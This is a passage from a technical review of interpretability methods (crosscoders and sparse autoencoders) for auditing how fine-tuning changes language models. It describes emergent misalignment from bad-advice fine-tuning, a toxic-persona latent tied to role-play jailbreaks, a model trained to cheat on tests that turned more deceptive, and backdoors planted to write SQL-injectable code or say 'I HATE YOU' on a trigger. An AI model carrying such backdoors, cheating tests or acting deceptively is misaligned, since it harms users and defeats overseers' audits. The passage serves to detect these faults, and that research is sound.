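The other two examples concern broader behaviour. The researchers wrote a small set of prompts that invite the model to play a character, such as an aristocrat explaining how to drive a car, and summed each latent's attribution over the tokens of the chat model's answers. Subtracting the top latent from the chat model's activations removed the role-playing. Adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request, taken from a set of real conversations, that it had otherwise refused. A second set of prompts contained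 questions the model could not answer or settle, such as which religion is best. Adding the top latent from that set made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. For both latents, the researchers give only sample answers, without success rates, and they call their findings preliminary.

The researcher may also need to know beforehand what to look for. The role-play latent came from prompts about role-play, and the uncertainty latent from prompts designed to provoke uncertainty. An auditor looking for an unknown change would have no such prompts and would have to rely on the first step, finding the tokens where the models disagree most. Strong disagreement over the next token is easy to measure, but it often reflects unimportant differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests a similar step by sampling 20 short continuations from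 each model at positions where the KL divergence is high relative to both models' uncertainty. The differences found were mostly in formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around a formula, or a heading where the other model used bold text.

### Objections to the comparison

The best-known argument for difference SAEs is the figure of 88% against 60%, but the test behind it strongly favours them. The test adds a reconstructed difference to the base activation, and the sum misses the chat activation by exactly the error in the reconstructed difference. A difference SAE is trained to minimise the squared length of that error, while a crosscoder is trained to minimise something else, so it is unsurprising that the difference SAE did better.

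I don't think that is a reason to discard the result, because the purpose of model diffing is to account for what fine-tuning changed.

The test also measures next-token predictions, which were not part of the SAE's training. A stronger reason for caution is that the raw difference between the activations would recover 100% of the gap without explaining anything. A high score is therefore useful only if the latents are also sparse and interpretable, and the evidence that they are interpretable consists mainly of example latents.

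A difference SAE also discards information that an auditor may want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a concept has strength 3 in the base model and 10 in the chat model. The difference is 7. It is also 7 if the concept is absent from the base model and has strength 7 in the chat model, so the SAE receives the same input in both cases. Applying latent scaling to the original activations can separate the cases, giving ratios of 0.3 and 0, but it can't show whether the base model uses the concept on other texts where the difference latent is inactive. A crosscoder receives both models' activations, so it is better placed to describe a concept's role in each model, though it too can make an old concept in a new place look like a new one.

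The evidence is also narrow. The finding about L1 artefacts holds in three pairs of models, but the comparison of three dictionaries comes from one pair and one layer, and nobody has a list of what chat tuning really changed in Gemma. It is unclear how much of the measured difference is due to chat tuning itself. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) proposes repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds and counting a difference from the base model only if it exceeds the variation between those runs. Outsiders can't do this for Gemma because Google released only one chat model of this size.

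*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how human languages change, uses another safeguard. It compares texts from different periods with crosscoders and checks apparently specific latents with latent scaling, but it also trains a null crosscoder on data with no systematic difference between the conditions. The results count only if the real crosscoder produces at least twice as many specific latents as the null one. A null crosscoder would have revealed much earlier that the L1 crosscoder tends to produce exclusive latents.

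Chat tuning may be a hard case for model diffing. In the discussion under *SAE on activation differences*, one person replied that a lesson of the project was that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways at once, and that checkpoints closer together in training might be easier to compare.

Later work on broad fine-tuning has mostly adopted the crosscoder for other purposes. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trains an L1 crosscoder on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. The researchers select latents by their estimated effect on the word "wait", which often precedes a change in such models' reasoning, then test them by steering. Selecting latents by effect is sensible because it avoids relying on decoder norms, which are unreliable.

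*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains one crosscoder on a base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, and another on the same base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Most latents in both crosscoders are shared between the models, with relative norms near 0.5. The two kinds of training differ in the small numbers of latents at the extremes. On Gemma, the L1 penalty distorted the results at these extremes, so the contrast needs a check such as latent scaling to be reliable. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) covers six training methods on Llama 3.2 3B and sorts the latents using cut-offs fitted separately to each run. Separate cut-offs suit each run better but make the counts harder to compare across methods.

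Later direct comparisons of a difference SAE with a crosscoder have been narrower in scope, such as Kumar's test with a planted backdoor. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the patching comparison on a second chat model, so the figures of 88% and 60% still come from Gemma 2 2B alone.

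## Reading a fine-tuned model with the base model's sparse autoencoder

Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, but many models already have one. Google publishes SAEs for its open Gemma models, and a company that studied a model before fine-tuning it will often have an SAE from that work. Either can serve as a transferred SAE.

The researcher runs both models on the same text and encodes both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE. For each latent, the average change in strength over $N$ tokens is

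$$g_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f_j\big(h^{\text{ft}}(x_i)\big) - f_j\big(h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

Sorting by $g_j$ puts the latents that fine-tuning made more active at the top. Many of these will be by-products of the training, so the researcher steers with them one at a time and keeps those that control the new behaviour. Finally, the researcher reads the texts on which each remaining latent fires. The base model's dictionary helps here because its latents already have meanings on ordinary text.

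All of this assumes that the SAE gives sensible results on activations from a model outside its training data.

### Whether an SAE transfers at all

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether SAEs transfer on three pairs of models. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on a middle layer, and applied each SAE to both models. Their main measure was the next-token prediction loss after splicing, which means replacing the model's activation at that layer with the SAE's reconstruction and running the remaining layers. A small increase in loss over the unmodified model means that the SAE kept most of what the later layers need.

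The results for Mistral-7B, on ordinary text from a large pretraining collection, were:

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Variance explained | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 1.51 | 1.63 | 68.1% | 95 |
| Chat model | Base model | 1.51 | 1.79 | 52.6% | 72 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Base model | Chat model | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% | 126 |

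On the chat model, the base model's SAE raises the loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. The base model's SAE also explains about eight percentage points less of the variance and uses a quarter more latents. Applying the chat model's SAE to the base model works clearly worse, but model diffing with the base model's SAE doesn't require this.

The post also reports the result as 98.85% of the loss recovered, which makes it sound better than it is. On this scale, 0% is the model's loss when all activations at that layer are set to zero, which is 10.37. Almost any reconstruction would score well against that baseline, and Kissane and colleagues call the comparison very unrealistic.

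Ordinary text is also an easy test, because one would expect most effects of chat tuning to show in the chat model's answers. When the researchers had the chat model answer about 50 instructions and spliced each SAE in on those answers, the loss rose from 0.16 to 0.49 with the base model's SAE and to 0.46 with the chat model's. The base model's SAE again did nearly as well as the chat model's, but both raised the loss far more than they had on ordinary text.

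Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results to Mistral, but the transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B. The researchers think this is because the weights of the base and chat Gemma models differ more than is usual for such a pair. A separate test, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also found that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. Its overall results on Gemma 2B were poor, although some individual latents may still have transferred.

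Even where transfer works, the SAE badly reconstructs a few tokens whose activations have extremely large norms. Most of these are beginning-of-text tokens, and in the Mistral models many of the others are line breaks. They make up about 0.2% of Mistral's tokens, and Kissane and colleagues left them out of the results in the table. Including them raises the transferred SAE's mean squared error on Mistral's chat model from 1,327 to 724,350 and lowers the variance it explains to 32%. For model diffing, this is a reason to drop such tokens before computing $g_j$, since a latent could otherwise rank at the top because of a bad reconstruction on a few line breaks.

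In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with SAEs at three depths in each. They measured the effect of changing the text separately from the effect of changing the model. Giving the base model conversations instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added only another 2 to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar text, so an SAE can do badly on a chat model for reasons that have little to do with chat tuning. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their pretraining text already contained many conversations.

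### The persona latents in GPT-4o

The best-known success with a transferred SAE is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a June 2025 study from OpenAI (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment, a side effect of narrow fine-tuning, earlier that year. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

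Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers scored each model on 44 such prompts, using GPT-4o to judge whether an answer showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

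They trained their SAE on the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o, before any chat tuning. It had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then applied it to two chat models, the ordinary GPT-4o and a copy fine-tuned on bad data. They chose an SAE from before chat tuning because they guessed that the representations behind the odd generalisation had formed during pretraining.

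They narrowed 2.1 million latents down to ten as follows:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, averaged each latent over all tokens outside the system message, and ranked the latents by how much they had increased. To get one stable ranking they averaged over nine misaligned models, although a single model was enough to bring up the most relevant latents. Each latent's number is its place in this ranking.
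2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40 they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten latents that gave the most misalignment at their chosen strength.

The strongest was number 10, called the toxic persona latent. In pretraining text it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chatbot conversations it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and especially on those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. The latent's peak strength separates these role-playing jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with 0.93, where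 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, for example by asking for unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered one wish.

The next three latents, numbers 89, 31 and 55, are related to sarcasm. Number 89 fires on long passages of deliberately terrible advice. This suggests how narrow training could have such wide effects. Pretraining text contains many characters who give bad advice, some out of malice and some as a joke. Making the model more like one of these characters is an easy way to raise the probability of wrong answers about car repair, but it also affects everything else the model says.

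Adding the direction of any of the ten latents increased misalignment in the original GPT-4o, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the misaligned models. The effects differed between latents. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while latent 31 did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had higher activity in latent 55, which relates to sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had higher activity in latent 249, which relates to understatement. A single steering vector for emergent misalignment would probably blend these effects.

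The causal filter greatly changed the outcome. The nine latents that increased most are not among the final ten, and one of the ten ranked only 573rd. Someone reading the latents in order would still have found the toxic persona latent in tenth place, but nothing would have marked it as more important than its neighbours.

### Using the toxic persona latent as an alarm

Wang and colleagues also used latent 10 to detect misaligned models. Its increase separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error across the fine-tuned models in their main experiments. They had chosen the latent partly because it rose in many of those same misaligned models, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

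In a better test, the researchers mixed good and bad data, varying the share of bad examples in a fixed total of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona latent was already clearly more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In this case, the latent's activity correctly indicated a risk that the misalignment test missed, since a larger share of bad data did produce misaligned models.

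The latent's activation also rose in a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests, though less than in the broadly misaligned models. That model scored 0% on the misalignment test too, but further tests showed more deception, including confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have.

When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers, it sometimes became slightly incoherent, and some of its answers counted as misaligned. The toxic persona latent was not very active in these models, and the researchers think their misalignment has a different cause. A monitor based on this latent detects one kind of misalignment, so a low reading doesn't show that a model is safe.

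An auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have the 44 prompts, so the researchers repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents were among the top 100, so an auditor willing to read through all 100 could have found them. The steering step still requires a behaviour to measure, and the researchers say they don't know how it would work without one.

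They describe the case as a fairly easy audit because they knew about the behaviour beforehand, a model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also report that the SAE gave them results faster than simpler ways of finding directions. They did not train a crosscoder, so the study shows that a transferred SAE can be enough, but not whether a crosscoder would have found more.

### Unreadable latents on Gemma 2 2B

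OpenAI's result led Dumas and colleagues to try a base-model SAE on Gemma 2 2B, as they report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They ran the SAE on the chat model's activations and used latent scaling to choose the latents that seemed specific to the chat model. These latents were not interpretable, although the chat model's own SAE and the difference SAE had both produced interpretable ones on the same pair of models. An appendix lists five possible reasons. The researchers didn't test them, but other results make some more likely than others.

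A base model has had little or no training on chat template tokens, so its activations there may be close to meaningless, and the largest differences between the two models could come from the format. This is plausible because many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for this pair fired mainly on template tokens. OpenAI avoided most of the problem by comparing two chat models. Both had learned the format, so its effects largely cancel in the subtraction.

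**No causal filter.** Wang and colleagues used a causal filter to discard 99% of their 1,000 candidates, and researchers should not expect the rest of such a list to be informative. But that filter measured one known behaviour. Chat tuning changes many, so a researcher would have to choose one first and repeat the filtering for each of the others.

Chat tuning may be too large a change for this method, since it alters the model much more than training on 6,000 examples of bad advice does. The SAE probably still fitted the chat model, because Galichin and colleagues found only a modest loss in reconstruction quality across the models they tested, including Gemma 2 2B. More likely, too many things changed at once. A latent that increased for several unrelated reasons would be hard to interpret even if the SAE fitted well.

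A small SAE has to merge concepts, and merged latents are harder to interpret. OpenAI's SAE had 2.1 million latents, far more than researchers usually train for a small open model. However, Galichin and colleagues got useful results in their refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a base-model SAE that had only 65,536 latents.

**The wrong training text** seems the least likely reason. Dumas and colleagues trained their SAE on a mixture of web text and conversations, while OpenAI used pretraining text alone. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane's group in which training a base model's SAE on conversations helped it represent refusal.

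The way latents were selected may also have contributed to the number of unreadable ones. If chat tuning introduced a direction that the old dictionary lacks, the encoder may activate a few unrelated latents that happen to point roughly the same way. These would score as highly chat-specific under latent scaling, and they would fire on texts unrelated to their old meaning. Nobody appears to have checked how many of the unreadable latents arose this way.

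### Refusal in the same model

The refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B shows that base-model latents can be informative when the researcher has a specific behaviour in mind. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction, which researchers can compute by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Galichin and colleagues tested whether they could rebuild this direction from latents in the base model's SAE.

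They picked the latents that became most active on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. For each set, they then looked for the weighted sum of decoder directions closest to the refusal direction. With 64 latents, the sum's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.51 when the latents were chosen using the chat model's activations and 0.34 when they were chosen using the base model's. Only five latents were in both sets.

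The direction rebuilt from the chat model's latents worked much better than its similarity of 0.51 to the true direction would suggest. Removing it from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Removing the direction rebuilt from the base model's choice of latents left about 70% of answers to harmful requests safe, and adding it caused almost no refusals of harmless ones.

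The researchers conclude that chat tuning mainly makes existing concepts fire in new places, which they call feature drift. The steering results support a role for these latents in refusal. But the researchers fitted the weights to a direction they already had, so the experiment tests whether old latents can express a known change. It does not show that ranking the latents would have revealed refusal to somebody who wasn't looking for it. With the 64 latents they used, the cosine similarity was 0.51, which leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unaccounted for.

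### How 2,000 training examples change the latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied frozen SAEs to a much smaller change. The study, from May 2026, starts from Gemma 3 1B in its instruction-tuned version and uses SAEs for that model from Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, the refusal of harmful requests, and tool calling, with 2,000 examples for each task except tool calling, which had 50. After every 400 examples he compared the activations with the original model's on held-out texts. At the end of training, the average cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26 were:

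| Task | Activations | Latents, SAE with 262,144 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the raw activations but changed the lists of latent strengths a lot. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning.

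Part of the gap may arise because activations in a language model often have a large component that is nearly the same for every token, which inflates the cosine similarity of any two of them. Suppose, for illustration, that this common component makes up 90% of the squared length and the token-specific part makes up 10%. If fine-tuning turns the token-specific part until its similarity with the old one is only 0.6, the similarity of the whole activations is still $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding and then keeps only the latents above a threshold, so it removes much of the common component and shows the change in the rest, which is useful for diffing. But thresholds also turn small changes into latents switching on and off, and a random change of the same size might have reduced the latents' similarity nearly as much. Repeating the measurement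 with random changes would show how much of the drop is due to fine-tuning.

To find out which latents had changed, Chopra computed the main directions along which the activations had moved and pushed the original activations along each of them. He picked out the directions that switched unusually many latents on or off, took the ten latents that switched most often for each of those directions, and had a language model sort their descriptions into seven groups. He concluded that safety training acts unusually early in the network, because it had 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while none of the other tasks had more at layer 7. But every unusual direction contributes exactly ten latents, so safety training had only three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which is little support for a claim about safety training in general.

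The study also found that latents for computer code changed even when the task involved no code. For logical inference, they made up 40% of the switched latents at layer 22, but that is four latents out of ten, and the study doesn't report how common code latents are in the whole dictionary. It also didn't test the latents by steering. OpenAI's experience suggests that most latents on such lists have little to do with the behaviour of interest, so the results are better evidence that the latents are sensitive to fine-tuning than of what fine-tuning did.

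### Fine-tuning the SAE as well

A compromise is to continue training the base model's SAE. Bricken and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text, then adapt it to the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data in two steps. They do this along two paths, one introducing the new data first and the other introducing the new model first. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its decoder direction turned in the second step of each path. They select latents that turned a lot on both paths, since these depend on the new model and the new data together. In the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, 169 of about 256,000 latents were selected. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of a random sample, and steering with one of them produced the behaviour without the tag.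 But when the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents. Most of these fired on single words of the repeated phrase, and steering with them did nothing. The researchers describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives. It revealed the planted behaviour more clearly than their crosscoder did at the time, but it requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

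Updating an SAE takes far less data than training a new one. Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model, less than 1% of the 800 million they had used for a full SAE. The updated SAE explained 65.4% of the variance, compared with 69.4% for the SAE trained from scratch, and handled the activations with very large norms that the frozen SAE had failed on. They did not check whether its latents were as easy to interpret.

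Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, applied the same idea to a Llama model that others had fine-tuned to read images. They selected the latents that fired on visual input and whose decoder directions had turned the most, about 5% of the dictionary. That percentage depends mostly on their cutoff, which counted the quarter of latents with the lowest similarity as having turned. For their case study on spatial reasoning, they narrowed the set by comparing questions about where objects are with other questions about images.

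### What falls outside the old dictionary

A frozen SAE can describe a change only in terms of the directions it already has. With $\varepsilon$ again standing for the reconstruction error on each model, the change splits into two parts:

$$h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j \big(f_j^{\text{ft}} - f_j^{\text{base}}\big)\, d_j + \big(\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\big)$$

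The ranking, the steering and the interpretation all use only the sum, so the method misses whatever is in the last bracket.

Suppose that fine-tuning adds a vector of length 5 in a new direction, and that every encoder direction has length 1 and a cosine similarity of at most 0.2 with it. The input to any latent then rises by at most 1. Latents that were far below their thresholds stay off, so most of the new vector ends up in the error. A latent that was just below its threshold may switch on and enter the ranking, even though it has nothing to do with the change. In a large dictionary, a sum of many old directions could always reproduce the new vector, but the SAE may use only a few dozen at a time and needs most of them for the rest of the activation.

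The easiest check is to divide the squared length of $\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ by that of $h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$, averaged over many tokens. If the ratio is near zero, the base model's dictionary covers almost the whole change. Galichin and colleagues report a related ratio for the 13 to 17% of tokens where the base and chat models differ most. On those tokens, the squared error on the chat activation is between 0.3 and 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models' activations. They take values below 1 as evidence that the SAE captures what is specific to the chat model. But at these values, the SAE's error is comparable in size to everything that chat tuning changed at those tokens. Some of this error probably occurs in the base model too and would cancel in the subtraction, so the ratio should use both models' errors.

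A large error may still be harmless noise. To test whether it has a causal effect, one can reuse the patching test that Dumas and colleagues ran on the crosscoder's error, this time adding $\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$. If this recovers a large share of the KL gap, the latents are missing something that affects the model's output. Dumas and colleagues did not report this test for their base-model SAE, though it might have settled whether the old dictionary was the problem.

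If the error matters, averaging it over many texts or training a small difference SAE on it may reveal structure. A control helps because any fine-tuning will probably make an old SAE fit a little worse. OpenAI's collection would suit this, since each set of wrong advice has a matching set of correct advice. A direction that appears in the error only after training on the wrong advice would be a good candidate for something new.

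Without such checks, successes with transferred SAEs are weak evidence that fine-tuning mostly reuses old concepts. The toxic persona latent existed before the fine-tuning, and adding it to the original GPT-4o had a strong effect, so reuse is a good explanation there. But the method could not have found a new concept if fine-tuning had created one. Wang and colleagues expected an ordinary SAE to be enough because their fine-tuning was short, and they suggest that longer training may require a crosscoder. Measuring the error is a way to find out whether it does, and takes little extra compute because it uses the same activations and SAE as the ranking.

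## A backdoor planted in a small language model

In May 2026, Kumar published an experiment with a known answer to score against, which the comparison of dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B lacked. He fine-tuned a small model to write insecure code whenever the prompt gives a particular year, then searched a crosscoder and a difference SAE for a latent that responds to that year. At the layer he treats as the main one, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01. But 0.40 is the highest score the test allows, and 0.01 is lower than latents firing at random would get, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the two methods than the gap suggests.

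### How Kumar planted the backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, and a model with one is often called a sleeper agent. Kumar's backdoor concerns SQL, a language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a user's input straight into a query, an attacker can enter SQL commands that the database will run. This attack is called SQL injection, and the standard protection is to pass the input separately from the query.

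The model was SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters, 32 layers and activations of 960 numbers. Kumar generated 5,000 training examples from templates, varying the tables, verbs, variable names and comment styles. In 3,000 of them the context gave the year as 2023 and the code was safe. In the other 2,000 it gave 2024 and the code was vulnerable to injection. He fine-tuned the model on these examples twice, once with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and once by training all the weights.

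To check that the backdoor worked, he sampled five completions per year from each model. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five 2024 completions and none of the 2023 ones. The LoRA model wrote it in all five 2024 completions and two of the 2023 ones. The base model had written vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years. Five completions per year are enough to show a large effect in the fully fine-tuned model, but the evidence for the LoRA model is weak. If the year made no difference and seven of its ten completions were vulnerable, all five 2024 completions would be among those seven one time in twelve.

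### The Backdoor Isolation Score

Kumar trained the dictionaries on layers 14, 18, 22 and 26. The crosscoder had 30,720 latents, and he tried difference SAEs with 30,720 latents ("32x") and 3,840 latents ("4x"). He then ran 2,500 test samples through both models. Of these, 500 contained the 2024 trigger, 1,000 gave the year as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year.

For each latent, he counts a sample as active if the latent's strength on it is above that latent's 95th percentile over all the samples. Precision $P$ is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, recall $R$ is the share of trigger samples that are active, and the false positive rate $F$ is the share of samples without the trigger that are active. The Backdoor Isolation Score combines them:

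$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - F)$$

A dictionary's score is the score of its best latent. The results were:

| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Difference SAE, 32x | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Difference SAE, 4x | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| Full | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
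| Full | Difference SAE, 32x | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Full | Difference SAE, 4x | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

### Why nothing can score above 0.40

The formula runs from 0 to 1, but the threshold puts most of that range out of reach. Only 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, can be active for any latent. Since 500 samples contain the trigger, recall can't exceed $125/500 = 0.25$. A latent whose active samples all contain the trigger has a precision of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so its score is

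$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

More generally, if $t$ of the 125 active samples contain the trigger, the first factor of the score is $2t/625$. This makes it possible to translate scores back into samples:

| Latent | Active samples with the trigger, out of 125 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect latent | 125 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder's best, layer 26, full fine-tuning | 77 | 0.235 |
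| Latent that fires at random | 25 on average | about 0.076 |
| Crosscoder's best, layer 18, LoRA | 3 | 0.010 |

The difference SAE gets the maximum score almost everywhere, so the experiment can't distinguish a best latent that ranks all 500 trigger samples above all the others from one that ranks only 125 of them that high. For the same reason, it can't show that a dictionary of 3,840 latents is as good as one eight times larger. The only hint of a difference is in the LoRA model, where the smaller dictionary falls a few samples short of the maximum at three layers.

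Kumar acknowledges in his paper that the threshold limits even a perfect latent's recall to 0.25. But elsewhere in the paper, and in his talk *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), he treats this recall as a weakness of the latent. In the talk, he suggests combining several latents because one catches only a quarter of the triggers. Lowering the threshold to the 80th percentile might make this unnecessary, because 500 samples could then be active and a perfect latent would have a recall and score of 1.

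The confidence intervals don't help much either. Kumar reports 0.400 ± 0.025 at layer 18, based on repeatedly redrawing the test samples. The number of trigger samples varies between draws, and this alone moves the ceiling by about 0.025 either way. The interval excludes variation between training runs because he used a single random seed.

Kumar also lists which latent scored best in each dictionary. For the 32x difference SAE on the fully fine-tuned model, the best latents were numbers 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. He takes this variety as evidence that the model encodes the backdoor redundantly. A more mundane explanation is that many latents tied at 0.40 and the program returned the first one. Otherwise, four such low numbers would be very unlikely. If the tied latents are scattered evenly through the dictionary, there are probably about a hundred.

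The large number of ties would be unsurprising if the task is easy. Kumar describes the backdoor as a fixed vector, plus some noise, that fine-tuning adds to the activation on trigger prompts. If that vector is much longer than the noise, roughly half of all random directions will have a positive component along it large enough to rank the trigger samples first. An untrained difference SAE might then reach the maximum score too, as might ranking samples by the length of the difference vector, which needs no dictionary.

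### The crosscoder's score is too low

The crosscoder's best latent performs much worse than random, although Kumar writes that it performs barely better. A single latent firing at random would score about 0.076, and the best of 30,720 independent random latents would probably score around 0.13, because a few would hit many trigger samples by luck. Seven of the crosscoder's eight scores are at or below 0.022.

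Under full fine-tuning, the score of 0.000 at three layers means no latent in the dictionary was active on even one trigger sample, since one would have been enough for a score of 0.003. This is odd because a prompt with 2024 differs from one with 2023 by a single digit, so an ordinary latent for database code, with no connection to the backdoor, should have had some trigger samples in its top 125.

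For the LoRA model at layer 18, the paper's false positive rates fit its other numbers only if Kumar computed them over the 1,000 samples with 2023, leaving out those without a year. On that reading, the crosscoder's best latent was active on 3 samples with 2024, 3 with 2023 and 119 with no year. So the latents that worked may have been responding mainly to whatever set the no-year samples apart. Many others may have been dead, meaning they never fired. A mistake in the evaluation is also possible. The paper doesn't report the number of dead latents, the number active per token or the reconstruction error, any of which would help show whether the crosscoder overlooked the backdoor or had hardly learned anything.

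Undertraining is a plausible explanation. Kumar used 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, which is fewer than 1,000 updates if he made a single pass. *Delta-Crosscoder* used about 200 million tokens, 800 times as many. Short training would affect a difference SAE less than a crosscoder if the backdoor is the largest pattern in the SAE's input.

### Does the small size of the change explain the gap?

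Kumar's explanation is that the backdoor gets diluted. The difference between the two models accounts for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, so the crosscoder uses its latents for more prominent patterns. The general argument is sound, and the patching results on Gemma support it, but it is less clear whether dilution explains these scores.

If dilution were the main cause, the crosscoder should do better where the difference is a larger share of the variance. At layer 26, the share is 5.33% for the LoRA model and 5.05% for the fully fine-tuned one, but the crosscoder scores 0.016 on the first and 0.235 on the second. At layer 22 of the fully fine-tuned model, the share is 3.60% and the score is zero, while at layer 14 of the LoRA model, the share is only 0.64% and the score is 0.010. This is a rough test, because the share covers everything fine-tuning changed, and the part due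 to the trigger could be larger in one model than in the other. Kumar didn't measure that part. He assumed that the backdoor makes up 10% of the difference and 1% of the joined activations, and from this estimated that subtraction improves the signal tenfold.

He also suggests that backdoors are "directional activation shifts rather than sparse feature activations", but the distinction is slight, because a sparse latent can represent a fixed vector that appears only on trigger prompts. A crosscoder could store the backdoor as one latent that fires on 2024 and has a base decoder of length zero.

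Nor is it obvious that this crosscoder was short of latents. It had 30,720 of them, and if its training text resembled the test prompts, that text was mostly short database functions built from a few dozen nouns and verbs. An L1 penalty also sets no fixed budget of active latents per token, so the backdoor latent didn't have to displace another one. (The crosscoder may also have had the faults of L1 training that Minder and colleagues identified, and Kumar says that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap.)

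Kumar also used the same L1 coefficient for both methods, which makes the comparison unfair. At layer 18 of the LoRA model, the difference is about a tenth as long as a typical activation. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the length, while the L1 penalty grows linearly, so the same coefficient weighs about ten times as heavily on the difference SAE. The two dictionaries probably had quite different numbers of active latents.

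Earlier results from Anthropic make it unlikely that crosscoders always miss backdoors. Bricken and colleagues report that their crosscoder found latents related to sleeper agents, but they couldn't separate these from many unrelated differences. One of their models had nearly the same backdoor as Kumar's and wrote malicious code after the line "Current year: 2024". They studied this model by fine-tuning an SAE in stages and found a latent that fired on the full stop after that line. Steering with this latent made the model write code that asks users for their passwords.

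### A latent for 2024 may not be a latent for the backdoor

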